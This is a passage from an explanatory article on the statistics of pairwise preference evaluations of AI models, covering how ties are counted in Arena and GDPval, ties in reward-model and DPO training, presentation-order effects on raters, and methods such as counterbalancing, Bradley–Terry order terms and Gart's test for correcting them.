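Tang and colleagues then grouped all 106,000 text battles by the gap between the two models' ratings. In almost every group, draws were about as common as elsewhere, with a risk ratio close to 1. They were less common only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where the risk ratio was between 0.89 and 0.96.

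Lee grouped Arena votes by pair of models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, closer pairs tied more often, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and preference margin. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those with margins of 0.10 or less. The correlation is imprecise, since its 95% interval would run from about −0.76 to −0.29 with the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis, but even −0.29 would be a clear relationship.

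The results differ partly because one analysis uses pairs and the other uses single votes. A pair's tie rate averages hundreds of votes, which removes most of the chance variation. Suppose that tie rates average 13% and vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 8 points, roughly the spread that Lee reports. A correlation of −0.575 across pairs would then correspond to about −0.14 across individual votes. The margin could therefore predict a pair's tie rate well and still be nearly useless for predicting whether the next vote will be a tie.

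That can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues' risk ratios are also averaged over thousands of votes. If ties are nearly twice as common among close pairs, as Lee's medians suggest, sorting battles by rating gap should show the difference.

The size of the gaps probably matters too. Half of Lee's pairs had margins above 0.321, which is a win rate of 82% or a gap of about 265 Elo points. The tie models predict a noticeable drop in ties at a gap that large but very little drop at smaller ones. The predictions below assume that evenly matched models tie 36% of the time.

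| Gap in Elo points | Rao–Kupper tie rate | Davidson tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 100 | 34% | 35% |
| 200 | 27% | 32% |

Both models would therefore predict a risk ratio near 1 if most battles were between opponents less than 100 points apart. Tang and colleagues grouped the battles by percentile, so their results don't show how many points separated the opponents in each group.

The two studies may also define draws differently. Tang and colleagues report a share of draws that matches the 35.7% of Arena votes that are either ties or "both are bad". Lee's tie rates are much lower, which suggests a narrower definition. Whether both answers are bad depends on the question and the voter's standards as well as on the gap between the models, so counting "both are bad" votes as draws would weaken any link between draws and how closely matched the models are.

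Both findings can be true, because a rating averages over many questions while a vote concerns two particular answers. A strong and a weak model may give equally good answers when someone asks for the capital of France. A tie is therefore only weak evidence that two models are close in ability, even though it is good evidence that their answers were close in quality. A high tie rate over hundreds of varied questions is stronger evidence that the models are close, if the questions weren't unusually easy. Researchers could test this explanation by predicting each vote from both the rating gap and the difficulty of the question, keeping ties separate from "both are bad" votes.

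### When a tie counts as a success

In some evaluations, a tie is a good result for one side. In GDPval, experts compare unlabelled work by AI models and human professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and they can call a tie. *GDPval* (2025) reports that experts rated the work of the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

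That figure counts every tie as a success for the model. The model lost the other 52.4% of comparisons, so it lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. Counting ties as successes for the professionals instead gives them a success rate of at least 52.4%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2, a later model, scored 70.9% for "wins or ties", up from 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI described it as its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". How far above that level depends on the number of ties, as the table shows for three possible tie rates.

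| If ties were | Wins only | Half a vote for each tie | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.9% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| 20% | 50.9% | 60.9% | 63.6% |
| 30% | 40.9% | 55.9% | 58.4% |

GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost if fewer than 41.8% were ties. The claim that it outperformed the professionals is therefore probably right, but the margin could be anything from modest to large.

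When two sides are equal, each has a "wins or ties" score of 50% plus half the tie rate, not 50%. For example, if a quarter of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, each side wins or ties 62.5% of the time. Readers therefore can't judge how close a model is to equality without knowing the tie rate.

Counting ties as successes suits some questions. An employer who wants to know whether an AI model could replace a piece of work at lower cost may be satisfied with work just as good. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, applies this reasoning to GDPval tasks, counting the full value of the task for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss. But an employer who wants the best available work needs wins and losses counted separately from ties.

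GDPval's public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a "wins plus ties" figure, while Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows the win rate by default. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports Elo scores for its own version of the test, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual Elo scale, that nine-point gap gives Claude Opus 5.5 an expected score of 51.3% against Muse Wonder Full. Elo scores make it easy to rank many models, but they don't show how many comparisons ended in ties.

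### Ties in training data

Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train AI models. In one common method, they train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot on pairs of answers labelled "better" and "worse", without a reward model. Both methods normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which does not allow for ties, so developers have tended either to make raters choose or to discard close pairs. Meta, for example, discarded pairs with similar answers when it trained Llama 3.

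Two early papers from 2024 looked at the cost of each practice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed what happens when raters have to choose. They assumed that votes follow Rao and Kupper's model and that raters with no preference pick at random. A reward model trained on the forced votes then underestimates how much better one answer is than another. If Δ is the true difference in score, the reward model learns

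Δ + log [(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks the difference. In the worked example, Rao and Kupper's estimate of Δ was 0.323 and ν was 1.69, so the reward model would learn 0.302, about 6% too little. The error grows when raters call ties more readily. If they call ties on half of the pairs with equally good answers, ν is 3, and the reward model would learn 0.243 when the true difference is 0.323.

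The result depends on raters choosing at random when they have no clear preference, but the kidney experiment suggests that people often lean one way. Liu and colleagues also had AI models label the ties in their main experiment, because few datasets of human preferences included ties. Training that accounted for ties gave better results, but the experiment doesn't show how large the benefit would be with human votes.

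Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether close pairs are worth keeping. For machine translation, they had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. They also trained a model to summarise online posts. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made both translations and summaries worse, because DPO still treated one member of each pair as the winner.

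When the researchers replaced Bradley–Terry with Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's, they could add the tied pairs without that loss. Training on a tie moved the two answers' scores closer together. It also kept the trained model closer to the original, which developers often want because heavy training on preferences can damage other abilities. However, these "ties" were pairs of answers with nearly equal automatic scores, and a person might have clearly preferred one answer in some of the pairs.

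## Does the order of presentation change what people choose?

People sometimes choose an output because of where or when they saw it. In some studies this hardly affects the result, while in others it outweighs the difference between the outputs. People favour the first item in some experiments and the second in others.

Order can mean order in time or position on a screen. Someone who tastes two juices or plays two voice clips has to compare the second with a memory of the first. When two answers are on screen together, the reader can look back and forth, but an answer's position on the left or right, or at the top or bottom, may still matter. The two kinds of order overlap because most people read the top or left answer first.

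An order effect can come from a habit of picking one position when unsure, or from a real change in how the item seems. Reversing the question helps to distinguish the two. Suppose 60% of people name the first of two equal weights when asked which is heavier. When asked which is lighter, about 60% will again name the first if they are choosing out of habit, but only about 40% will if the first weight really feels heavier. The same test would work for AI outputs if half the raters were asked which answer was worse.

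### Weights, tones and durations

In 1860, Fechner noticed that the order in which people lifted two weights affected which one they judged heavier. He called this the time-order error. Researchers have since found it in hearing, vision and taste (Sierra, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2022, *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*).

Psychologists still disagree about how much of the error comes from habit. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which changing the question, much as in the example above, hardly changed the error. That is evidence against habit as the main cause. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana still attribute most of the error to biased guessing by people who are undecided.

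One perceptual explanation is that memory of the first item drifts towards the average of what the person has recently seen or heard. Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014), in *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, tested this by asking people which of two tones was higher. One tone in each pair was always 1,000 Hz. The other was always higher for 49 people and could be higher or lower for another 152.

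| Other tone | Correct when the 1,000 Hz tone came first | Correct when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Always higher | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| Higher or lower | 84.4% | 76.2% |

The advantage switched from one presentation order to the other even though the task was the same. When the other tone could be higher or lower, the average was close to 1,000 Hz. A remembered 1,000 Hz tone therefore stayed about where it was, but any other remembered tone drifted towards 1,000 Hz and became harder to distinguish from it. When the other tone was always higher, the average was above 1,000 Hz, so a remembered 1,000 Hz tone drifted up towards the tone that followed. With the order reversed, drift helped on the hard trials, because a first tone only slightly above 1,000 Hz drifted up and away from the 1,000 Hz tone that followed.

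The second group called the first tone higher in 49.2% of trials, so a habit of choosing one position can't explain their results. Order still changed their accuracy by eight points, an effect that an analyst who looked only at the 49.2% figure would have missed.

Hellström's model is more general. It assumes that people mix each item with a reference level, which comes from their earlier experience, and that the two items can have different weights in the mixture. The perceived difference between the first item and the second is

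d = u{[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)r₁] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)r₂]} + b

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the perceived sizes of the two items, r₁ and r₂ are the reference levels, s₁ and s₂ are the weights, and u sets the scale. The last term, b, is any habit of favouring one response. For two equal items of size ψ with the same reference level r, the formula shrinks to

d = u(s₂ − s₁)(r − ψ) + b

Suppose the first item has a weight of 0.7, the second has a weight of 0.9, and the reference level is 5. If both items are size 7, the first seems like 6.4 (0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5) and the second like 6.8, so people tend to pick the second as larger. If both are size 3, the first seems like 3.6 and the second like 3.2, so people tend to pick the first.

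The direction of the order effect therefore depends on whether the items are above or below what people are used to, and on which item has more weight. The second item often has more, but Hellström found the reverse for short tones played close together. Hellström and colleagues tested the model by having students compare the lengths of two intervals. Mixing shorter and longer intervals in the same block of trials, which should move the reference level, shifted the order effect as the model predicted.

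The length of the gap between the items also matters. Sierra and colleagues had people compare a fixed interval of 120 milliseconds with one that varied. When the fixed interval came first, the average error was 6.8 milliseconds with a gap of 0.4 seconds, and −4.2 milliseconds with a gap of two seconds. Individual errors varied much more, with standard deviations of 16 to 17 milliseconds, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's error. When the varying interval came first, the average error was larger and never changed direction.

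If Hellström's model also applies to quality, listeners comparing two excellent synthetic voices would tend to choose the one they heard second, and listeners comparing two poor ones would tend to choose the one they heard first. This is speculative, because the experiments behind the model tested judgments of physical size, not preference.

### Preferences between juices

Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, studied preferences directly in two rhesus monkeys. In 241 sessions, the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, shown as coloured squares on a screen. The two offers appeared together in some trials and one after the other in the rest. The researchers mixed the two kinds of trial at random and used the same offers in both.

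When the two juices were offered one after the other rather than together, the monkeys chose less consistently and favoured the second. They also chose their preferred juice more often than its usual value to them would predict. The team recorded from brain cells that track the value of each offer and found no sign that the monkeys valued a juice more when it came second. The bias towards the second offer appeared only when the monkeys compared the two values, so neither a simple habit nor a change in how good the item seems can explain it.

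Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also favoured the second of two successive offers. But in grapefruit juice tests by Hasegawa and colleagues, 288 people showed no clear tendency to pick the first sample. The monkeys chose between pictures of juice, whereas Hasegawa's participants tasted it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Text on one screen

Presentation order has mostly had small effects when people compare texts side by side. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) report crowdworkers' votes on 13,952 pairs of arguments from an online debate site. Most of the arguments were a few sentences long. One worker judged each pair on each of three qualities: logic, rhetoric (how persuasive it is) and dialectic (how much it helps to settle a disagreement).

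| Quality | A | B | Tie | A's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 44.6% | 41.0% | 14.4% | 52.1% |
| Rhetoric | 41.8% | 40.6% | 17.6% | 50.8% |
| Dialectic | 43.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% | 51.0% |

On logic, A led by 503 votes out of 11,941. That is 4.6 standard deviations from an even split if the votes were independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the organisers assigned arguments to the slots at random, position moved the win rate by about two percentage points. If they didn't, A may have had slightly better arguments.

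Repeating pairs with the sides swapped gives better evidence. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI answers in many languages, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons. On average, people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time and did not favour either side. Position therefore decided at most about a tenth of those verdicts, and probably fewer, because people also change their minds for other reasons.

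*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported an order bias of 20% among people comparing 750 pairs of AI answers. This figure shows that raters were inconsistent, not that they favoured a slot. The study counted a pair as biased towards the first slot if the rater picked whichever answer came first in both orders, and likewise for the last slot. Someone choosing at random would pick the first slot both times in about 25% of pairs, and the last slot both times in another 25%. Evidence that raters favoured a slot would have to come from the difference between the two shares, but the paper gives only the larger one for people. Model judges can be much more sensitive to order. According to *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four of them picked the same slot in both orders on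 between 24% and 53% of pairs.

*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) reports a clearer order effect in people. Crowdworkers read questions about English usage from an online forum and picked the most correct answer from a randomly ordered list. When there were two answers, they chose the second more often than the first (p < 0.000001). With roughly 900 votes, that p-value implies the second answer won at least 58% of the time. Burghardt and colleagues couldn't explain why.

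With eight answers, people favoured the ones near the top instead. The preference also reversed with only two answers when the researchers showed a made-up vote count beside each one and listed the higher count first. The top answer then won 58% of the time. The order effect therefore varied even with the same kind of text on the same kind of page, so an analyst could not have assumed a single effect in advance.

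### Why most programmers took the top completion

The largest effect by far is in Copilot Arena, a code editor extension that shows two completions, one above the other. In its first analysis of the votes, Arena reported that 82% of the completions people accepted were the top one. The order was random, so better models could have been on top more often only by chance.

The position affected some models more than others.

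| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | 48.9% |

The two models' scores differed by about six points when averaged over both positions, but moving either model from the top to the bottom lowered its score by more than 60 points.

These figures also show that some people looked at the bottom completion and chose it when it was good enough. If a fixed share of votes went to the top out of habit, every model would lose the same share when it moved to the bottom. Sonnet lost 63 points and Gemini Flash lost 72. With more than 10,000 votes on nine models, each percentage is probably based on about a thousand votes, so a nine-point difference would be too large to put down to chance. Arena had no explanation for the difference.

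The two slots differed in the keys used to accept them as well as in position. Chi and colleagues report that programmers pressed Tab to accept the top completion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Programmers already use Tab to accept the single suggestion that ordinary tools show. The top completion was therefore the default as well as the easier choice, and a programmer who found it good enough had little reason to read the other.

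Arena reports a median of seven seconds before a choice and takes this as a sign that people were reading the completions. It doesn't show that they compared them, because seven seconds could be enough to read one completion carefully or to glance at two.

The votes also leave out everyone who rejected both completions and kept typing. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions but collected only 11,604 votes. If people who disliked the top completion usually kept typing without looking at the bottom one, the top slot would get a high share of the votes even if nobody preferred it to the alternative.

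Arena could separate the effect of the key from the effect of position by swapping the keys for a random half of users. If those users mostly accepted the bottom completion, the key would be the main cause. If they still mostly accepted the top one, the cause would be reading order or screen position. Without that experiment, the 82% reflects the effect of the whole interface, including the keys, so it can't be used to estimate how much people prefer whatever is on top.

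### The excess of B votes in MultiPref

MultiPref is a public set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the judgments favour answer B over answer A by 1.78 to 1, so B won about 64% of the judgments that were not ties. In a dataset this large, an imbalance of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

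B may have won more often because the stronger model was usually in that slot, rather than because of presentation order. An average lead of 100 Elo points for B would be enough to produce the whole excess. Jha doesn't report how the dataset's creators assigned answers to A and B, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

One of Jha's checks suggests that some models may have been in one slot more often than the other. Jha tried five rules for combining two raters' votes into one label, and ranked the six models separately on the experts' and the crowdworkers' labels. Four rules gave the same ranking for both groups. The fifth, which gave priority to A over a tie and to a tie over B, ranked four of the six models differently for the two groups. Jha attributes this to the excess of B votes, but if every model had appeared equally often as A and as B, a rule that favours A should have helped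 them all by similar amounts. The evidence is weak because several models were so close that a small disturbance could have reordered them.

Pairs in which the same model wrote both answers would be a better test, if MultiPref includes any. Neither side has a stronger model in those pairs, so B should win about half of the decisive votes if uneven assignment caused the excess. If B still won about 64%, position would be the likely cause, unless the creators had sorted the answers in some other way, such as by length. The excess is still unexplained, so it doesn't prove that people prefer the second answer.

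### When is the effect large?

Presentation order appears to matter more when the items are close in quality. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, White and Peek (2025) had 30 people compare Hubble Space Telescope images. Each page showed a reference image and between three and 15 others in random order, and people picked the ones most like the reference. They tended to choose images in the slots nearest to it. This tendency grew in later rounds, when all the images were very similar, and White and Peek suspect that it arose when people thought no choice was better than another. The size of the effect may differ for pairs, since every page in this study offered more than two options.

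Presentation order would change the results of close pairs more than those of lopsided ones even if it influenced raters equally on every pair. For example, if being first adds 0.2 to an output's log-odds of winning and being second subtracts 0.2, an output that would otherwise win half its votes wins 55% when it is first and 45% when it is second, a difference of ten points. An output that would otherwise win 90% wins 92% when it is first and 88% when it is second.

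Viewing items one after the other also seems to affect choices, but the only direct comparison with simultaneous viewing here comes from the two monkeys. Raters of synthetic voices and videos usually have to rely on memory, so it's reasonable to expect stronger order effects for them than for raters of short texts.

Long outputs are probably similar, since a reader who has to scroll can't see both answers at once. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared long pairs with short ones. The nearest evidence is from Burghardt and colleagues, whose crowdworkers favoured the top of the page when it had eight answers but not when it had two. They also studied Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which in 2009 began to show answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. They found that a slightly higher position could raise an answer's chance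 of getting a vote by up to 30%, and that the effect depended largely on the number of answers on the page. In both cases, readers had more options as well as more text, so length alone may have less effect.

Low effort is also a plausible cause, because someone who stops reading after the first acceptable answer will rarely choose the second. Copilot Arena's votes fit that explanation, but nobody varied raters' effort there. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning some raters to write a sentence about each output before voting, then checking whether order affected those raters' choices less than it affected everyone else's.

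The evidence that unequal controls contribute to the order effect is also indirect. Copilot Arena's effect is much larger than any in the studies where people chose between two texts and could enter either choice equally easily, and its two keys are the most obvious difference. But its users were also busy with their own work and had a familiar default, so the comparison can't show how much of the 82% is due to the keys.

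## How can an order effect be balanced, estimated and removed?

Because organisers can't stop raters from favouring a position, they can show each output in each position equally often, so that both benefit equally. With enough votes, the better output should then win, but its win rate will be too close to 50% unless the analyst corrects for the order effect.

Suppose that A would beat B in 60% of decisive votes if position didn't matter, and that being first adds 1.516 to an output's log-odds of winning while being second subtracts 1.516. The first of two equally good outputs would then win 82% of the time, which was the top completion's share in Copilot Arena.

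| Presentation | A's log-odds | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0.405 | 60% |
| A always first | 1.921 | 87% |
| A always second | −1.111 | 25% |
| A first half the time | 0.241 | 56% |

If a study always presented A second, B would win three out of four votes, and collecting more votes would only make this wrong result look more certain.

### Choosing an order for each vote

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random before each vote. This suits a public site, where the number of votes per pair isn't known in advance. But the split may be uneven. A's expected win rate is 62% if it is first in 60 of 100 votes, but 50% if it is first in 40. About 6% of studies with 100 votes will have a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40.

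Exact counterbalancing removes this source of luck. Organisers can make two versions of the task and give each to half the raters. One version shows A first on the odd-numbered prompts, and the other shows A first on the even-numbered ones. Each prompt then appears equally often in both orders, and each rater sees A first half the time. Shuffling the prompts separately for each rater hides the alternating pattern.

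Balancing by prompt matters because A may be much better on some prompts than on others. If A is shown first on most of the prompts that favor it, its wins there will look like an order effect. Balancing by rater limits the bias from raters who habitually favor one position. Over 20 comparisons, a rater who always picks the left output gives A 20 votes if A is always on the left, but only 10 if the sides are balanced.

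### Showing the same rater both orders

Organisers can also show each rater the same pair twice, with the positions swapped. This is similar to a crossover trial in medicine, in which each patient receives both treatments. The course notes *Crossover trials* explain that randomly assigning patients to take A then B, or B then A, separates the effect of the treatment from the effect of when they took it. Each patient's response to one treatment is also compared with their own response to the other, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

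The main risk with raters is that they remember their first vote on a pair and repeat it. Suppose they all do this, and half of them saw A first the first time. A would then win 56% of the votes in each order, so the combined votes would show no order effect even though order influenced the first votes. The effect would still be visible in the first votes alone.

Reed (2005), in *AB/BA Crossover Trials*, describes the equivalent problem in medicine, called carry-over, in which the first treatment still affects the patient during the second. Randomisation doesn't eliminate it. Reed recommends a "washout" period long enough for the first treatment to wear off, or a different design if researchers can't be sure that it has. For raters, a washout might mean several days or many other pairs between the two showings, though they may remember a striking answer for longer.

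If carry-over has occurred, the usual advice is to analyse only the first period. This can discard a lot of evidence. In Reed's example of 100 patients, the p-value for a difference between treatments was 0.0035 using both periods and 0.0495 using only the first. Analysts of pairwise votes can also keep only each rater's first vote on a pair. A much smaller order effect in the second votes than in the first would suggest that raters remembered their earlier choices.

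One pair can also affect the next, for example if an excellent answer makes the following ones seem poor. The thesis *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) covers round-robin designs that equalise this carry-over between competitors. Shuffling the prompts for each rater is an easier way to spread the carry-over out. For most studies, it is safer to give the two orders to different raters and swap only a few pairs to check consistency.

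### Recovering the lost margin

In the example, balancing the order identifies the right winner but shrinks A's margin from 10 points to 6. Being first raises A's win rate by 27 points and being second lowers it by 35, so the two effects don't fully cancel. By Lee's rule, the number of decisive votes needed to detect the preference rises from about 263 to 731.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the win rates recovers the original figure:

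(1.921 − 1.111) / 2 = 0.405

This corresponds to a win rate of 60%. Half the difference between the two log-odds is 1.516, the order effect.

The calculation assumes that position adds a constant amount to the log-odds. If instead 62% of votes went to the first output out of habit and the rest followed quality, A would need to win 66% of the quality-based votes to get 87% of all votes when first and 25% when second. Both assumptions fit the two win rates, so the corrected figure could be 60% or 66%. In either case, A is better and 56% understates its lead.

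### Adding order to the statistical models

Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write the probability that item i beats item j when i is first as

p = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

The factor γ multiplies the odds of whichever item is first. A value of 1 means no order effect, and in the example γ is 4.55, the exponential of 1.516. The same model can be written in terms of scores:

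log [p / (1 − p)] = λᵢ − λⱼ + (α/2)x

Here x is 1 if item i is first and −1 if it is second. Moving an item from second to first adds α (3.032 in the example) to its log-odds. Some programs report α/2 and others α, so it is worth checking which one a program uses.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the order effect even if each pair appeared in only one order. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining votes from several model judges, allows this. If raters saw A before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three log-odds cancels the score differences and leaves three times α/2. The estimate relies on the Bradley–Terry rule holding exactly, so this approach is better for salvaging an existing study than for designing a new one.

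The order effect can't be estimated if every comparison is with a common baseline that always comes first, because it can't be distinguished from a difference in the baseline's quality. Analysts can still compare the other systems with one another, since all of them came second.

David's 1988 model combines the order effect with Davidson's model of ties:

P(i wins) = e^(λᵢ + αx/4) / D

P(j wins) = e^(λⱼ − αx/4) / D

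P(tie) = νe^((λᵢ + λⱼ)/2) / D

D is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. As before, ν sets how common ties are. The order effect raises one item's score by α/4 and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the gap between them changes by α/2. According to Butler and Whelan, Davidson and Beaver had already modelled ties and order together in 1977.

The table applies David's model to the earlier example in which A won 45 comparisons, B won 30, and 25 were ties.

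| Presentation | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 45.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| A first | 71.1% | 10.4% | 18.5% |
| A second | 19.2% | 58.1% | 22.7% |

Ties become rarer in both orders because position gives one output a large advantage, so a study with a strong order effect may underestimate the tie rate. *LLMAdBench* (2026) fits an algebraically equivalent model to people's votes on where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer.

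Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, extends David's model so that both effects can change with the average score of the two competitors, written m. The order effect α becomes α₀ + α₁m, and the numerator for a tie becomes

e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m)

The order effect is α₀ for a pair with an average score of zero, and it changes by α₁ for each additional point in that average. In the tie formula, β₀ is the logarithm of ν, and β₁ makes ties more common among strong pairs if positive and among weak pairs if negative. If α₁ and β₁ are both zero, the model is David's model.

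Glickman tested the model on 24,888 chess games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. White moves first, so colour corresponds to presentation order. The estimate of α₀ was 0.363, which means White wins an estimated 54.5% of decisive games between two average players. For two players with scores of 2, about 350 Elo points above average, the estimate was 55.4%. The 95% interval for α₁ was 0.000 to 0.074, so the evidence that White's advantage grows with strength is weak.

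The evidence on ties was much clearer, with β₁ estimated at 0.120 and an interval of 0.103 to 0.138. If White's advantage is ignored, the model predicts draws in 23.8% of games between average players and 28.4% between the stronger pair. Glickman gives 48.9% for the stronger pair, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, since it doesn't follow from the model's formula.

These patterns may not carry over to human judgments of AI outputs, because two answers don't play against each other. Glickman suggests that strong chess players draw more because they make fewer mistakes, and that they make better use of the first move. Raters might call more ties between excellent answers because they find no fault in either, but they might also call more ties between terrible ones if "both are bad" counts as a tie.

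### Fitting an order term

Any program that fits logistic regression can estimate the order effect. Each vote takes one row, and the outcome is 1 if the first output won and 0 if the second did. Each system has a column that contains 1 when it was first, −1 when it was second and 0 when it wasn't in the pair. With three systems, the data might begin like this:

| First | Second | First won | A | B |
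|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C has no column of its own, which fixes its score at zero. In the statistical language R, the command is

`fit <- glm(first_won ~ A + B, family = binomial, data = votes)`

The coefficients for A and B are their scores, and the intercept is the order effect, α/2. It is positive if raters favour the first output and negative if they favour the second.

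With only A and B, the regression needs just A's column. If A wins 87 of 100 decisive votes when shown first and 25 of 100 when shown second, the intercept is 1.50 and A's coefficient is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.19. A's corrected win rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 68%. That interval assumes independent votes, so a study with several votes per rater should resample whole raters instead.

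*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the R package BradleyTerry2, analyses the results of seven baseball teams. Adding a term for playing at home gives a coefficient of 0.3023, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. The deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits, falls from 44.05 to 38.64. This drop of 5.41 exceeds the 5% significance cut-off of 3.84 for one extra parameter. The estimated gaps between the weakest team and the others also grow by about 3%, because ignoring home advantage had slightly shrunk them.

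Small studies can produce infinite estimates. If the first output wins every vote, for example, a larger order effect always fits the data better. The bias-reduced method in BradleyTerry2 always gives finite estimates, but votes like these still contain no information about quality.

For votes with ties, ordered logistic regression can use the same columns, with "second won", "tie" and "first won" as the outcomes. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) describes a closely related model, based on the normal curve, in which the order effect shifts both tie thresholds by the same amount. The order effect is therefore minus the average of the two thresholds. Agresti suggests the same kind of shift for graded votes.

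### Testing votes from both orders

The usual sign test counts the votes for A and B and ignores the order in which the outputs were shown. In the example with 100 votes in each order, A has 112 votes and B has 88, which gives z = 1.70 and a p-value of 0.09. Gart's test instead compares how often raters pick the first output when it is A with how often they pick it when it is B.

| | Picked first output | Picked second output |
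|---|---|---|
| A first | 87 | 13 |
| B first | 75 | 25 |

If A and B were equally good, the two rows should differ only by chance, however strongly raters favoured the first position. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives z = 2.16 and a p-value of 0.03. The same votes are stronger evidence once the analysis accounts for order. Rayner and Best (1997), in *How Order Affects the Sign Test*, recommend routinely using their version of Gart's test instead of the sign test when equal numbers of people see each order.

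This also reduces the number of votes a study needs. Votes are more predictable within each order than overall, so their average variance is 0.149 instead of about 0.25. Replacing 0.25 with 0.149 in Lee's formula lowers the requirement from 731 decisive votes to about 435. That is still well above 263, because a vote that mostly follows position contains less information about quality.

Prescott's test extends Gart's test to include ties, placing each one between a vote for the first output and a vote for the second. Reed describes a consensus that Prescott's test is the best of the traditional tests when there is no carry-over.

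If the same raters judged every pair in both orders, the analyst should treat the two votes as one result. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 pairs this way and don't remember their first votes. With the same preference and order effect as before, the expected results are:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A both times | 216 |
| B both times | 96 |
| First output both times | 656 |
| Second output both times | 32 |

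McNemar's test compares two such counts by dividing their difference by the square root of their sum. For A against B, it gives z = 120/√312 = 6.8. The same test for the order effect compares 656 with 32 and gives z = 23.8. Several pairs from the same rater are still related, so these tests can also overstate the evidence.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses model judges to compare AI-generated research ideas, notes that counting a pair's two votes separately would double the apparent sample. It fits the Bradley–Terry model only to pairs with the same winner in both orders and reports the rest separately. This is useful, but dropping the inconsistent pairs from the model can exaggerate the margin. In the example, A wins 216 of the 312 consistent pairs, or 69%, because requiring a win in both orders squares the odds from 1.5 to 2.25. Splitting the inconsistent pairs equally gives 56%,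 the same as the raw average, while averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives 60% again.

### When the order effect varies

A single order term can miss position bias that differs between raters. Suppose half the raters favour the first output by 1.516 and the other half favour the second by the same amount. A then wins 56% of votes in both orders, and the first position wins exactly half overall. The estimated order effect is zero, but A's margin is still too small, and only an analysis by rater would reveal the bias.

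Position bias can also make a rater seem less able to judge quality. In an example from *OSCAR* (2026), a judge has a discrimination of 1 and an order effect of 1. A statistical model without an order term estimates the judge's discrimination as 0.528, while one with the term recovers the true value. Both *OSCAR* and *DIAL* therefore estimate a separate order effect for each model judge.

This is harder with people, who usually cast fewer votes. Someone who judges 20 pairs provides only ten votes in each order. Analysts can estimate one order effect per rater pool, or use a model that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. To test whether the effect differs between pools, they can fit the data with one shared order term, then with a separate term for each pool. If the effect is the same, the drop in deviance should follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom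 for each extra term. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) uses the same kind of test to check whether groups of raters have different preferences.

Order can also affect some systems more than others. In Copilot Arena, moving from the bottom to the top raised the log-odds of winning by about 3.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 for Gemini Flash. Butler and Whelan describe a model that gives each competitor two strengths, one for each position. In the regression above, the analyst can fit it by adding an interaction between system and position, in the form of a variable that names the system shown first:

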